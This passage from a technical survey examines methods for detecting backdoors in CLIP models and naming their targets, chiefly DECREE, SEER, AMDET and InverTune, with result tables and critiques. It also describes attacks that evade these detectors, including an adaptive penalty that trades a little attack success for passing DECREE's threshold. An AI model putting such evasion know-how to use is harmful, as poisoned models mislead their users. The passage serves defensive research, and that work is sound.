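So far, the target has been a word that a long enough list would contain. When the target is a set of captions, the region of embedding space they define need not be centred on any one word's embedding. If the captions are about mushrooms, a scan for "mushroom" tests a point near the centre and works only if the backdoor's effect extends that far. It evidently does, since the model assigns most triggered images to the class name. Captions with less in common would be harder to cover with one label.

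When the attacker's target is a reference image, even a list of every possible sentence would not contain it, because in CLIP no text has the same embedding as a photograph. A good match between a text and a photograph has a cosine of about 0.25, which is an angle of roughly 75 degrees. If the photograph shows a red truck outside a warehouse, "truck", "loading dock" and "red vehicle" may all match it about equally well, but the attacker chose none of them as the target.

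The attacker could pick an image that is hard to describe, such as an abstract pattern, as the target. Triggered images might then match no text well, but they would still shift away from the texts that describe them correctly. That could be enough for an attacker who only wants a content filter to overlook an image. A search for the label that attracts triggered images would not measure this shift.

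### Optimising for a label and scoring a label

The figure of 4,600 years is the time it would take to optimise a separate trigger for each text. Comparing an image with a text takes far less time than optimising a trigger.

For each label, CLIP-Inspector's search takes about 1,000 forward passes through the image encoder and as many backward passes to compute how each pixel should change. The auditor has to start again for each new label, because a perturbation that moves images towards "banana" doesn't help find one for "mushroom".

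To score an image, the defender runs it through the image encoder once and compares its embedding with text embeddings computed beforehand. A CLIP embedding has at most 1,024 numbers, so comparing one image with a million texts takes about a billion multiplications, which a modern graphics card does in well under a second. At two bytes per number, the million text embeddings take up about 2 gigabytes. The defender must recompute them for each suspect model, since the attacker may have changed the text encoder too, but this takes only one pass through the encoder per text.

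Wang, Cai and colleagues timed each step of InverTune separately on one graphics card. The method first optimises one perturbation without a target label, then checks which of the 1,000 ImageNet labels gains the most images, and finally inverts a trigger for that label.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Optimise one perturbation | 74.4 minutes |
| Identify the target among 1,000 labels | 6.1 minutes |
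| Invert a trigger for one label | 11.3 minutes |

The first two steps together take about 80 minutes, while inverting a trigger for each of the 1,000 labels would take almost eight days. Sun and colleagues report different times for the same steps, about 20 minutes, 30 minutes and one hour, but by their figures the first two steps are also faster than inverting a trigger for every label. Most of the identification time is probably spent running the images through the encoder, so a longer list should add little.

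Scoring takes a lot of computation in some versions of CLIP. In the prompt-learning setup that Jindal and colleagues study, a small added network changes the text embeddings for each image, so the defender can't store them in advance. Scoring one image against a million texts would take a million passes through the text encoder.

For ordinary CLIP models, scoring takes little compute, so a defender can leave the list until the end. Sun and colleagues do this with a universal perturbation, optimised to cause errors on as many images as possible. Feng and colleagues search for a small trigger that makes the embeddings of different images similar, which requires no text.

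A list remains incomplete even when scoring takes little compute. The embeddings of all two-token strings would fill about 5 terabytes, which is manageable, but those of all three-token strings would fill about 243,000 terabytes. "Red mushroom in a forest" has five words and so at least five tokens. The defender doesn't need that exact caption, because "mushroom" is close enough to produce a response, but the list must contain something that close. Otherwise, some other text will still rank first.

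Scoring also requires an image whose embedding has already moved towards the target. An ordinary photograph of a dog matches captions about dogs whether or not the model has a backdoor, so comparing it with a million texts instead of a thousand does not help identify the target. The defender must first find a perturbation that activates the backdoor, without knowing which text to aim for.

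## Searching the embedding space instead of a list

In an image encoder with a backdoor, the trigger moves images of quite different things to nearly the same place in the embedding space, and a defender can look for this effect without any text. In 2023, Feng and colleagues built DECREE, a detector that searches for the smallest patch that makes the embeddings of all images alike. DECREE can show whether an encoder has a backdoor, but it does not name the target. SEER, a method from 2024, searches for the trigger and a matching point among the text embeddings at the same time, then looks up the words nearest to that point.

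### A patch that makes all images alike

DECREE relies on the dense area, the cluster that images with the trigger form in a backdoored encoder's embedding space. Feng and colleagues measured the average similarity of 1,024 CIFAR-10 photographs with and without the trigger.

| | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean encoder | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored encoder | 0.24 | 0.99 |

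The trigger makes the images slightly more alike even in the clean encoder, since they now share a visible feature. Without the trigger, the two encoders are hard to tell apart, so the defender has to find an image change that has the same effect as the trigger.

As in Neural Cleanse, the candidate trigger consists of a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$. The defender stamps it on a batch of $N$ clean images and computes their embeddings, scaled to unit length, $u_1,\dots,u_N$. DECREE then solves

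$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \lVert m\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}u_p\cdot u_q>0.99$$

The search minimizes the patch's size while keeping the average similarity above 0.99. The formula uses no labels or text, so each encoder needs only one search, whereas Neural Cleanse needs one per label.

The average similarity has a simple geometric meaning. If $\bar u$ is the mean of the embeddings, then

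$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}u_p\cdot u_q=\lVert\bar u\rVert^2$$

Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel out, so their mean is short. When the similarity is 0.99, the mean has length 0.995. The average cosine between the images and the mean is also 0.995, an angle of less than 6 degrees. In the clean encoder, the similarity is 0.29, so the length is 0.54 and the angle is about 57 degrees.

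A clean encoder has no dense area where the images' embeddings can gather, so only a large patch can make them this similar. DECREE therefore divides the size of the recovered patch by the largest possible size, which is 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 for a 224 × 224 colour image. It flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1.

The recovered patch amounted to 16.7% of the image in one clean CLIP encoder and 5.4% in a CLIP encoder with a text target.

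### Results on 444 encoders

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 333 backdoored encoders and 111 clean ones. Most were small encoders trained on CIFAR-10. The CLIP encoders were versions of OpenAI's ResNet-50. For the text targets, Feng and colleagues put the words "priority", "one" and "truck" into 18 templates to make captions such as "a blurry photo of a truck".

| Encoders | What fixes the target | Backdoored encoders flagged | Clean encoders flagged |
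|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, three sizes | reference image | 225 of 225 | 2 of 75 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | reference image | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | reference image | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | captions | 33 of 36 | 0 of 12 |

DECREE classified 439 of the 444 encoders correctly, with an AUROC of 0.998. All three backdoors it missed are in the row for CLIP with captions, the closest to the attacks that most defence studies use, and all three had the target "one". Feng and colleagues attribute the misses to the looser clusters that text targets produce. That may be part of the reason, but the backdoors with the targets "priority" and "truck" used the same 18 templates, and DECREE found all 24 of them.

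A slightly higher threshold would have caught the three without flagging a clean CLIP encoder. But a single threshold doesn't suit every architecture. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, the patch for a clean ImageNet encoder covers 11.1% of the image, which leaves little room to raise the threshold for that encoder.

These results are for strong backdoors. Feng and colleagues kept only encoders with an ASR of at least 99% for reference images, and set a minimum on another measure of backdoor strength for captions. The trigger's color also mattered. On small encoders with a 10 by 10 square as the trigger, the recovered patch averaged 3.7% of the image for a white square but 8.2% for a green one, not far below the threshold. Making the white square larger had less effect, and even when it covered 19% of the image, the recovered patch was only 4.9%.

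DECREE is also fast and needs few images. It took 15 to 20 seconds on a small encoder, while Neural Cleanse took about 5 to 10 minutes and first needed a classifier that took an hour to train. In one test, 50 images gave almost the same patch size as 1,000.

### What the patch can reveal about the target

DECREE's verdict depends only on the size of the patch. But the patch also moves image embeddings to a particular region of the embedding space, which a defender can compare with text embeddings. The defender stamps the patch on some clean images, averages their embeddings, and ranks a list of texts by cosine similarity to the average. A single vector represents the stamped images well because their embeddings all lie within a few degrees of one another.

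Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) used a version of this approach in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*. They planted backdoors in CLIP with captions about bananas and used DECREE to recover a patch. They then stamped the patch on images and used the model's predicted ImageNet class as the target label.

Abdelraheem and colleagues do not report separately how often this label was correct. They used it to repair the models, and on the smaller of two CLIP versions the repair brought the ASR below 1% for BadNets, Blended and WaNet. This is only indirect evidence that the label was correct, because a repair can work even when the label is wrong. In another experiment, they removed a backdoor aimed at "river" with a correction computed from a model whose backdoor was aimed at "orange".

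The search can also produce a name for a clean encoder. It only requires the image embeddings to gather in one place, which it can achieve there with a larger patch, and some text will be nearest to that place. The name is therefore worth considering only if the patch is small enough for DECREE to flag the encoder.

Even then, the patch may contain more than the attacker's trigger. The patches recovered from the small encoders were often less than half the size of the original trigger, but the one recovered from the CLIP encoder with a text target was almost five times as large (8,193, compared with 1,728 for the attacker's white square). Either the optimisation stopped at a poor solution, or the original trigger does not raise the similarity to 0.99 by itself and the search had to add to it. In either case, the extra area could move the images away from the target and towards some other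 text.

### Backdoors that DECREE misses

DECREE assumes that the trigger is fixed and works on nearly every class, that it is a patch, and that the attacker planted the backdoor in the image encoder. Feng and colleagues tried three more attacks to test DECREE outside these conditions. It detected one with a patch trigger, but missed CTRL, whose trigger covers the whole image, and SSLBackdoor, which had an ASR below 10%. The patches it recovered for the two missed attacks covered about 23% of the image.

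WaNet, a whole-image trigger, is highly effective on CLIP models poisoned with captions. Feng and colleagues had thought that such triggers were not much of a threat to encoders, because WaNet reached an ASR of only 10% in their tests, about chance level for ten classes. Abdelraheem and colleagues ran DECREE on caption-poisoned models, using two versions of CLIP with vision transformer image encoders, the smaller ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14. The table gives the size of the recovered patch as a share of the image.

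| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14.7% | 30.1% |
| BadNets | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Blended | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| WaNet | 9.2% | 4.4% |

DECREE therefore responds to some whole-image triggers, although it can only search for a patch. Abdelraheem and colleagues describe the patches for the backdoored models as an order of magnitude smaller than those for the clean ones. This is roughly true of BadNets, but the patch for WaNet on the smaller model differs in size from the clean model's by a factor of only 1.6 and barely passes the 10% threshold. They compare each suspect model with a clean one of the same architecture, which is more informative than a fixed threshold because the patches for the two clean models differ in size by a factor of two. This comparison is easy for models derived from OpenAI's CLIP, because the original is public.

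The same table has no entry for BadCLIP. Abdelraheem and colleagues cite Liang and colleagues' finding that DECREE fails to detect BadCLIP, so they had no patch from which to read a label. Some newer attacks also avoid the concentration that DECREE relies on, or hide it from the search, as Liu and Zhang (2025) describe in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*. In *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025), DECREE flagged none of the ten backdoored CLIP models.

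Feng and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about DECREE. They trained small encoders with an added penalty for making triggered images similar to one another, and averaged results over ten encoders for each penalty weight.

| Weight of the penalty | ASR | Size of the recovered patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 8.4% |
| 1 | 69.9% | 14.0% |
| 2 | 31.0% | 27.6% |

They conclude that an attacker can hardly evade DECREE and keep a high ASR. But the 10% threshold lies between the second and third rows. If the values between them follow a straight line, an attacker could reach the threshold with an ASR of about 87%, losing only a modest amount of ASR to avoid detection.

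DECREE also cannot detect backdoors planted through prompt learning, since they leave both encoders unchanged. Jindal and colleagues found that in this case the embeddings of triggered and clean images largely overlap, but the vectors that the small added network produces for triggered images form a tight cluster. A search like DECREE's might find the backdoor if it measured similarity among those vectors instead.

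### A similar test for triggers in text

Wang, Zhang and colleagues developed a detector called AMDET for triggers hidden in text. It compares the tokens within a text, whereas DECREE compares the images within a batch. A text encoder produces one vector per token, and when a text contains a trigger, these vectors become abnormally alike, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. This is apparently because the other tokens direct most of their attention to the trigger, which then dominates the result. AMDET inserts an adjustable vector at the start of ordinary texts and optimises it to make the token vectors alike and to make the output differ from both the model's output for the original text and a clean version of the model's output for the altered text.

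A clean model can respond in a similar way. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found a vector that made OpenAI's own text encoder ignore the rest of the text. They compare this vector to a universal adversarial perturbation. AMDET therefore also checks how the loss changes around the solution, since planted backdoors tend to sit in a smooth, regular basin. On 3,600 models, half of them backdoored, the average F1 was 0.90 and a scan took five to six minutes. About one in eight of the CLIP models that AMDET flagged was clean. The method also depends heavily on comparison with the clean version of the model. Without the comparison term, it found none of the backdoored models in one test.

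AMDET recovers an approximation of the target's embedding without starting from a target, but it does not return the target in words. In CLIP models, the recovered embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 to 0.88 with the output for the real trigger. Wang, Zhang and colleagues passed them to an image generator and got pictures that resembled the attacker's target. A person could describe the target from these pictures without a word list, but AMDET covers only triggers hidden in text.

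### Searching for the trigger and the text together

For triggers in images, Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *SEER*, obtain a name by including a text embedding in the search. Besides the mask $m$ and the pattern $\Delta$, they optimise a vector $F$ that stands for the unknown target text. Because $F$ is a point in the embedding space and not a string of tokens, gradient descent can move it freely. With $f$ for the image encoder and $A(x)$ for a stamped image, the loss is

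$$\mathcal{L}(m,\Delta,F)=(1-S)+\lambda_1\lVert m\rVert_1+\lambda_2\lVert F-F_0\rVert_2$$

where $S$ is the average cosine similarity between the stamped images and $F$:

$$S=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\cos\big(f(A(x)),F\big)$$

The first term pulls the stamped images and $F$ together. The second keeps the mask small, and the third keeps $F$ close to its starting point $F_0$, in a part of the space where texts lie. The procedure has five steps:

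1. Compute the text embedding of each of the 49,152 tokens in CLIP's vocabulary, and take the average as $F_0$.
2. Set every value of the mask and the pattern to 0.5, and set $F$ to $F_0$.
3. Compute the loss on clean images and update the mask, the pattern and $F$.
4. Rank all the tokens by their cosine similarity to $F$, then repeat steps 3 and 4.
5. Compute a detection score from the final $S$, and return the ten highest-ranked tokens along with the trigger.

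SEER updates the mask, the pattern and $F$ together at each step, rather than alternating between image and text steps. When $F$ started at random values, the search often got stuck in a poor solution.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the search on a model with "airplane" as its target. The token "airplanes" rose from 34,662nd place to first after one iteration, and related words filled much of the top 20. In the clean version of the model, the top 20 tokens were less related to one another and kept changing rank.

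SEER is similar to DECREE, although their formulas look different. For a given trigger, the $F$ that maximises $S$ points along the mean image embedding $\bar u$, and the maximum is $\lVert\bar u\rVert$, the square root of the similarity that DECREE measures. Without the third term in its loss, SEER would also search for a small patch that makes all image embeddings alike. The text embeddings affect the search only through the starting point and the penalty for moving away from it.

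A photograph and a matching caption usually have a cosine similarity of about 0.25, but $S$ can be above 0.95 because $F$ doesn't have to be the embedding of any actual text. It can therefore move much closer to the images than a caption could.

The detection score is

$$AI=-\log(1-S)$$

and SEER flags a model if the score is above 3. With the natural logarithm, this corresponds to an $S$ of 0.95. The logarithm spreads out the values near 1, where clean and backdoored models would otherwise look similar.

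### How often SEER finds the target text

Zhu and colleagues trained ten backdoored and ten clean models for each of five settings. They poisoned 1% of the training images and fine-tuned only the image encoder. The "Dynamic" attack places its patch in a different position in each image. The scores are averages.

| Attack | Image encoder | Target | Clean score | Backdoored score | Backdoors detected | Target found | Top token |
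|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | ResNet-101 | beagle | 2.35 | 3.86 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | beagle |
| BadNets | ViT-B/16 | basketball | 2.63 | 4.20 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | basketball |
| Blended | ViT-B/32 | bird | 1.65 | 3.86 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | birds |
| Dynamic | ResNet-50x16 | tent | 1.78 | 4.34 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | tent |
| BadEncoder | ResNet-50 | stop | 2.32 | 3.25 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | stops |

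SEER detected 46 of the 50 backdoored models, or 92%, though Zhu and colleagues report the rate as over 92%. It flagged none of the 50 clean models. It found the target text in 45 of the backdoored models, or 90%, so when it found the correct text, it nearly always detected the backdoor too. SEER identified target labels in models of this kind before InverTune did, although Sun and colleagues, in the 2025 version of their paper, describe InverTune as the first method to do so.

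Scanning the ViT-B/16 model took less than ten minutes on an older graphics card. Zhu and colleagues estimate that Neural Cleanse would need about 20 days to test every token in the vocabulary.

SEER sometimes returns a word closely related to the target rather than the target itself. Zhu and colleagues count "birds" as correct for "bird" and "stops" for "stop", which seems reasonable. When they varied the size of a white square trigger from 4 to 32 pixels a side, SEER detected the backdoor every time and ranked "basketball" first for five of the six sizes. For the 24-pixel square, it ranked "nba" first and "basketball" second. A defender who looks at the whole top ten would probably guess the subject correctly, but not always the attacker's exact word.

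They also tried four less usual targets, with one result reported for each:

| Target | Top token | Score |
|---|---|---|
| on a table | table | 4.43 |
| stop sign | stop | 4.30 |
| enthusiastic | enthusiastic | 4.10 |
| % | %) | 3.30 |

Every candidate in the vocabulary is a single token, so SEER cannot return "stop sign" even if the search ends exactly at that phrase's embedding. It also cannot return a rare word that CLIP's tokenizer splits into pieces. A defender could get around this by ranking longer texts against the final $F$, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

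If a model has several backdoors, SEER identifies only one of the targets. In a model with eight triggers, each with its own target, SEER returned "tent" and none of the other seven. Scores were higher for models with two and four targets than for models with one, perhaps because the search can end at any of several targets. A defender who repaired the model only for the target SEER identified could leave other backdoors in place.

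### How far SEER's results extend

The main test covers only five target words, all common, and the ten models in each setting share the same word and attack. If the 50 models were independent, a rate of 92% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 97%. The real uncertainty is larger because the models within a setting are so similar.

Zhu and colleagues also chose the threshold of 3 after seeing the scores of the same models, so the detection rate and the absence of false alarms look somewhat better than they would on new models. The average score was 2.63 for the clean ViT-B/16 models and 3.25 for the models with BadEncoder, so the gap between clean and backdoored models can be narrow. As with DECREE, it would help to compare a suspect model with a clean one of the same architecture, because the average clean score varies from 1.65 to 2.63 between architectures.

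The backdoors were fairly strong. The poisoning rate was 1%, more than three times the usual 0.3%, and the example models for the five settings had an ASR of 96% or more. Every model also had a clean text encoder, whereas the usual recipe fine-tunes both encoders. Changes to the text encoder might not matter much, since SEER takes its token embeddings from the suspect model, but none of the tested models had such changes.

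SEER and DECREE both search for the same concentration of images, so an attack that hides it from one will probably hide it from the other. SEER also misses backdoors planted through prompt learning, for the same reason as DECREE. Zhu and colleagues did not test BadCLIP by Liang and colleagues, which DECREE misses and which appeared later in 2024.

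## Reading the target from a universal perturbation

DECREE and SEER search for an image change that brings all image embeddings together. InverTune, by Sun and colleagues, first searches for a change that makes the model mislabel as many images as possible, whatever the wrong labels are. In a backdoored model, the easiest way may be to activate the backdoor. Most of the wrong labels would then be the attacker's target, so the defender could identify it by counting them. InverTune then uses that label to repair the model.

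### Universal perturbations in clean models

The change that InverTune searches for is a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP). Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, define it as a single vector $v$ that meets two conditions when added to images $x$:

$$\lVert v\rVert_p\le\xi\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_x\big(\hat k(x+v)\neq\hat k(x)\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

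Here $\hat k(x)$ is the label the classifier gives to $x$. The budget $\xi$ limits the size of the perturbation, and $1-\delta$ is the fooling rate, the share of images whose label the perturbation must change.

Their algorithm goes through a set of images one by one. If $v$ does not yet change the label of an image, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that does, then shrinks $v$ back to the budget. They limited the change in each colour value to 10 on the scale of 0 to 255. On six standard ImageNet classifiers, the perturbations changed the labels of 78% to 94% of the validation images.

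None of these classifiers had a backdoor, but the wrong labels in one of them were still concentrated. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recorded the wrong label that most images of each class received, and for most classes it was one of a few "dominant labels". They suggest that these labels occupy large regions of image space. This result does not fit Sun and colleagues' assumption that a clean model spreads its wrong labels roughly evenly.

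Their own test of a clean CLIP model doesn't fit it well either. The perturbation had a dominant label there too, but the label changed from run to run, for example from "wool" to "desktop computer". This agrees with Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' earlier finding that a classifier has many different UAPs. When they shuffled the images and ran the search five times, they got five nearly unrelated perturbations. A backdoored model should concentrate much more strongly on one label than a clean one, or concentrate on the same label in every run.

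### Causing errors in CLIP

For CLIP, an error means that an image matches some wrong text better than the right one. Sun and colleagues write the search for the perturbation $r$ as

$$r^*=\arg\max_{\lVert r\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{k\neq y}s(x+r,t_k)-s(x+r,t_y)\Big]$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity, $t_y$ is the text for the correct class of image $x$, and $t_k$ runs over the texts for all other classes. The expression in brackets is the lead of the best wrong text over the correct one.

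The dog photograph has cosines of 0.26 for "dog", 0.22 for "cat" and 0.10 for "mushroom". The best wrong text is the cat caption, and its lead over the correct caption is 0.22 − 0.26 = −0.04. If a perturbation changes the cosines to 0.09, 0.08 and 0.21, the best wrong text becomes the mushroom caption, with a lead of 0.21 − 0.09 = 0.12. The loss would reward an equal lead for "cat" just as much, and it allows a different wrong label for every photograph. But the same perturbation has to work on photographs of dogs, trucks and teapots, so one that pulls them all towards a single text has an advantage.

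Sun and colleagues attribute this loss to *AdvCLIP* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), but that attack uses a different one. Zhou and colleagues train a small network to produce a patch that covers about 3% of the image, in the bottom-right corner. The training pushes the embedding of each patched image away from the embeddings of the original image and its caption. Another term scrambles which images are neighbours in the embedding space, and two more keep the patch inconspicuous. None of these terms uses a list of classes. On a clean ResNet-50 version of CLIP with an ImageNet classifier trained on top, one such patch led to errors on 94% of images.

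It is unclear which of the two losses produced InverTune's results. Sun and colleagues generated adversarial examples with AdvCLIP when they developed the method, and they say they constructed the UAP independently of the model's categories. That is true of AdvCLIP's loss but not of the formula they print. The shape of the perturbation is also uncertain. The formula allows any small change to the image, whereas Wang and colleagues, who reran the method for *GARD*, describe the perturbation as a local patch.

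### Counting the labels

Once the defender has the perturbation, identifying the target takes three steps:

1. Label a set of clean images with the suspect model and compute the share of each label $y$, written $P_{\text{clean}}(y)$.
2. Apply the perturbation to the same images, label them again, and compute the new shares, $P_{\text{adv}}(y)$.
3. Return the label whose share has risen most:

$$y_t=\arg\max_{y}\big(P_{\text{adv}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big)$$

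Sun and colleagues used 50,000 images. In a model with a BadCLIP backdoor aimed at "mushroom", 6 of the clean images got that label. With the perturbation, 48,623 did. The rise is

$$\frac{48{,}623-6}{50{,}000}=0.9723$$

or 97.23 percentage points. The count for "agaric" went from 67 to 1,132, a rise of 2.13 points. Only 245 images were left for the other 998 labels.

The subtraction corrects for labels that the model assigns too often even without the perturbation. It hardly matters for BadCLIP, but the model with a BadEncoder backdoor labelled 422 clean images "mushroom", although a balanced set of 50,000 would contain about 50 mushrooms. Without the subtraction, the method could pick such a label as the target even if the perturbation had no effect on it.

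### Results for six attacks

The target was "mushroom" in all six models, and the rule returned it every time. The table gives the number of images with each label before and after the perturbation, and the rise in percentage points.

| Attack | "Mushroom" | Rise | Runner-up | Images | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 18 → 19,981 | 39.93 | echidna | 34 → 11,675 | 23.28 |
| Blended | 18 → 30,547 | 61.06 | doormat | 64 → 2,442 | 4.76 |
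| SIG | 76 → 18,775 | 37.40 | agaric | 14 → 8,808 | 17.59 |
| WaNet | 18 → 13,206 | 26.38 | agaric | 60 → 13,056 | 25.99 |
| BadEncoder | 422 → 2,522 | 4.20 | pillow | 94 → 384 | 0.58 |
| BadCLIP | 6 → 48,623 | 97.23 | agaric | 67 → 1,132 | 2.13 |

BadCLIP gives by far the clearest result, and Sun and colleagues based the method on this attack. BadCLIP's patch comes from an optimisation much like a UAP search, so such a search unsurprisingly finds this backdoor more easily than a backdoor with an arbitrary trigger.

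For WaNet, "mushroom" beat "agaric" by 192 images out of 50,000. Sampling alone gives this gap a standard deviation of about 160 images, so "agaric" would come first in roughly one of eight fresh sets of images. A new run of the optimisation would add more variation. This is a minor problem for a defender who only wants to know the subject of the target, since either label gives it, but the result is too close to a tie to identify the attacker's exact word with confidence.

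With BadEncoder, "mushroom" rose seven times as much as "pillow", so there is little doubt that it came first. But it rose only 4.2 points, and Sun and colleagues do not report how much "wool" and "desktop computer" rose in the clean model. Without those figures, it is hard to say whether 4.2 points would look unusual to someone who didn't already know the target. In a later test by Wang and colleagues, a wrong label rose more, by 8.6 points.

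The small rise is probably due to BadEncoder's use of a reference image. The attack doesn't use captions, so nothing in it draws triggered images directly towards the mushroom text.

For BadNets, the model classified nearly a quarter of the images as the runner-up label, "echidna", which has nothing to do with mushrooms. "Echidna" may be one of the dominant labels that even clean models have, or the patch itself may look a little like spines. In either case, the search found a second way to cause errors, and it caused more than half as many as the backdoor.

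### Same text, different images

Sun and colleagues explain these results with two observations. They took photographs from ten classes, including mushrooms, and compared the image embeddings of the clean photographs, copies with the BadCLIP trigger, and copies with a UAP.

They first observed that triggered images cluster apart from photographs of real mushrooms. They later measured this separation for BadNets, SIG and BadCLIP on two image encoders. At most 0.1% of the triggered images lay nearest to the mushroom photographs; chance would give 0.1% if the comparison covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes. On average, the trigger moved images only 3% to 6% closer to real mushrooms.

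A defender would therefore learn nothing useful about the target by looking for photographs that resemble the triggered images. The connection to mushrooms appears only when the defender compares the images with text, so the identification rule counts text labels.

The images with the UAP also match the mushroom text, but they form yet another cluster, away from the triggered images. The average cosines for photographs from the nine other classes were as follows.

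| | With the mushroom text | With the text for their own class |
|---|---|---|
| Images with the trigger | 0.23 to 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.14 |
| Images with the UAP | 0.21 to 0.22 | 0.05 to 0.11 |

The UAP is slightly weaker at moving images toward the mushroom text and slightly better at moving them away from their own text. In every class, the mushroom text leads all others by more than 0.10, so the softmax gives it nearly all the probability.

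Two images can both have a cosine of 0.22 with the mushroom text, an angle of about 77 degrees, and still lie far apart, because many directions in the embedding space have the same cosine with a given text. Sun and colleagues conclude that the UAP exploits a weakness that the backdoor created, without imitating the trigger. *Adversarial Backdoor Defense in CLIP* (Kuang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) proposed an earlier defence based on the view that adversarial and triggered images resemble each other in the embedding space.

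The plots and cosines support the second observation better than the statistics in Sun and colleagues' appendix. To show that the two kinds of images lie apart, Sun and colleagues report how much the distances between them vary relative to the average distance. This ratio measures how uneven the distances are, but not how large they are.

To show that the model nevertheless treats both kinds of images alike, they report the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which was below 0.0004 in every case, including BadNets on ResNet-50. But in that model, the trigger sends 88% of images to "mushroom" and the UAP sends 40%, a difference that gives a divergence of about 0.5, over a thousand times larger. The tiny values would make sense if the softmax used the raw cosines without CLIP's factor of 100. Each image's probabilities would then be almost equal across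 all labels, so no two distributions could differ much.

### The theorem and its premises

The conference paper also contains a theorem which says that the UAP of a backdoored model must lead to the target. It rests on an assumption with three parts:

1. The trigger $P$ shifts the embedding of every image by about the same vector, so that $f(x+P)\approx f(x)+v$.
2. The vector $v$ is strongly aligned with the embedding of the target text.
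3. Moving an embedding along $v$ is consequently the most efficient way to increase its similarity with a text, and that text is the target.

The theorem concludes that the UAP is "functionally equivalent" to the trigger and makes the model assign arbitrary images to the target.

Because the target text is the easiest to approach, it will be the best wrong text for almost every image, so the proof replaces the maximum over all wrong texts in the loss with the similarity to the target text. It drops the other term, the similarity to the correct text, on the grounds that it falls anyway. This leaves a search for one perturbation that moves all images towards the target text. Since the images start in many different places, the perturbation has to push them in a common direction, which the proof takes to be $v$.

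How well the first part holds depends on the attack. In the BadCLIP model, the embeddings of most triggered images still lean slightly toward the text of their own class, as they would if the trigger only added the same large vector to every embedding. But WaNet warps the image, so the pixel changes differ between images and there is no fixed $P$ to add.

The second part fits attacks that use captions. It is doubtful for BadEncoder, where the attacker's target is an image. BadEncoder also has the smallest rise of the attacks.

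Most of the argument depends on the third part, the assumption that the target is the easiest wrong text to reach, which does not follow from the other two. If the trigger moves images strongly towards the mushroom text, then there is an effective way to reach that text, but it may be no easier than reaching some other wrong text through a weakness that the model had before the attack. Clean CLIP models have such weaknesses, as the patches by Zhou and colleagues demonstrate. The conclusion that a search for the easiest error ends at the target almost restates the assumption. For BadNets, the echidna images suggest that the assumption is only partly true.

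The assumption also describes movements in the embedding space, while the defender can only change pixels. Let $G(r)$ be the average lead that the search maximises, and suppose that the trigger is one of the changes the search may make. The best perturbation then satisfies

$$G(r^*)\ge G(P)$$

So if the optimiser finds the best solution, the UAP causes errors at least as strong as the trigger's. This inequality doesn't determine which label the errors produce, and it isn't guaranteed if the search allows only a patch while the trigger covers the whole image, or the reverse.

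### Testing whether any perturbation will do

Wang and colleagues tested how much the shape of the perturbation matters. They used two backdoored models, each with a ViT-B/32 image encoder and "mushroom" as the target. One had a BadVision backdoor, and the other had a BadCLIP backdoor triggered by a 16-by-16-pixel patch.

For each of 256 images, they optimised a faint change to the whole image and, separately, a 32-by-32-pixel patch in the centre. Both optimisations moved the image's embedding as far as possible from its starting point, without using the target or any text. The table shows how much the optimisation increased the probability of "mushroom" compared with a random perturbation of the same shape. It also shows where "mushroom" ranked among the 1,000 ImageNet classes by increase in probability over the clean images.

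| Backdoor | Whole-image change | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| BadVision (whole-image trigger) | +30.61 points, rank 1 | +0.03 points, rank 218 |
| BadCLIP (patch trigger) | +0.11 points, rank 147 | +3.43 points, rank 1 |

The target ranked first only when the perturbation's shape matched the trigger's. Otherwise it did not stand out from the other labels. The theorem does not distinguish between shapes, so it cannot be true in general. The shapes only had to be of the same kind, since a patch in the centre exposed BadCLIP's backdoor even though the real trigger has a quarter of the area and sits in a corner.

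Wang and colleagues optimised a new perturbation for each image, whereas InverTune optimises a single perturbation to work on all images. A universal perturbation may favour the backdoor more strongly, because the backdoor also works on all images.

Three of the six attacks, Blended, SIG and WaNet, have triggers that cover the whole image. InverTune identified the target for all three, even though its perturbation may be a patch. The patches that DECREE recovers also respond to Blended and WaNet. Perhaps a patch can contain enough of a simple repeated pattern, such as SIG's stripes, to activate part of the backdoor. BadVision's training against unrelated noise would make a partial match less effective. The two groups also used different image encoders, so the shape of the trigger may not be the only reason for the difference.

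### How close the perturbation comes to the trigger

The label counts can be used to check the strong form of the theorem, in which the UAP has the same effect as the trigger. The table compares the real trigger's attack success rate with the share of images that the UAP sends to "mushroom".

| Attack | Attacker's trigger | UAP |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 87.7% | 40.0% |
| Blended | 96.4% | 61.1% |
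| SIG | 82.6% | 37.6% |
| WaNet | 96.2% | 26.4% |
| BadEncoder | 80.1% | 5.0% |
| BadCLIP | 98.4% | 97.2% |

Only for BadCLIP are the two similar. In four of the other five models, the UAP sends most images somewhere other than the target.

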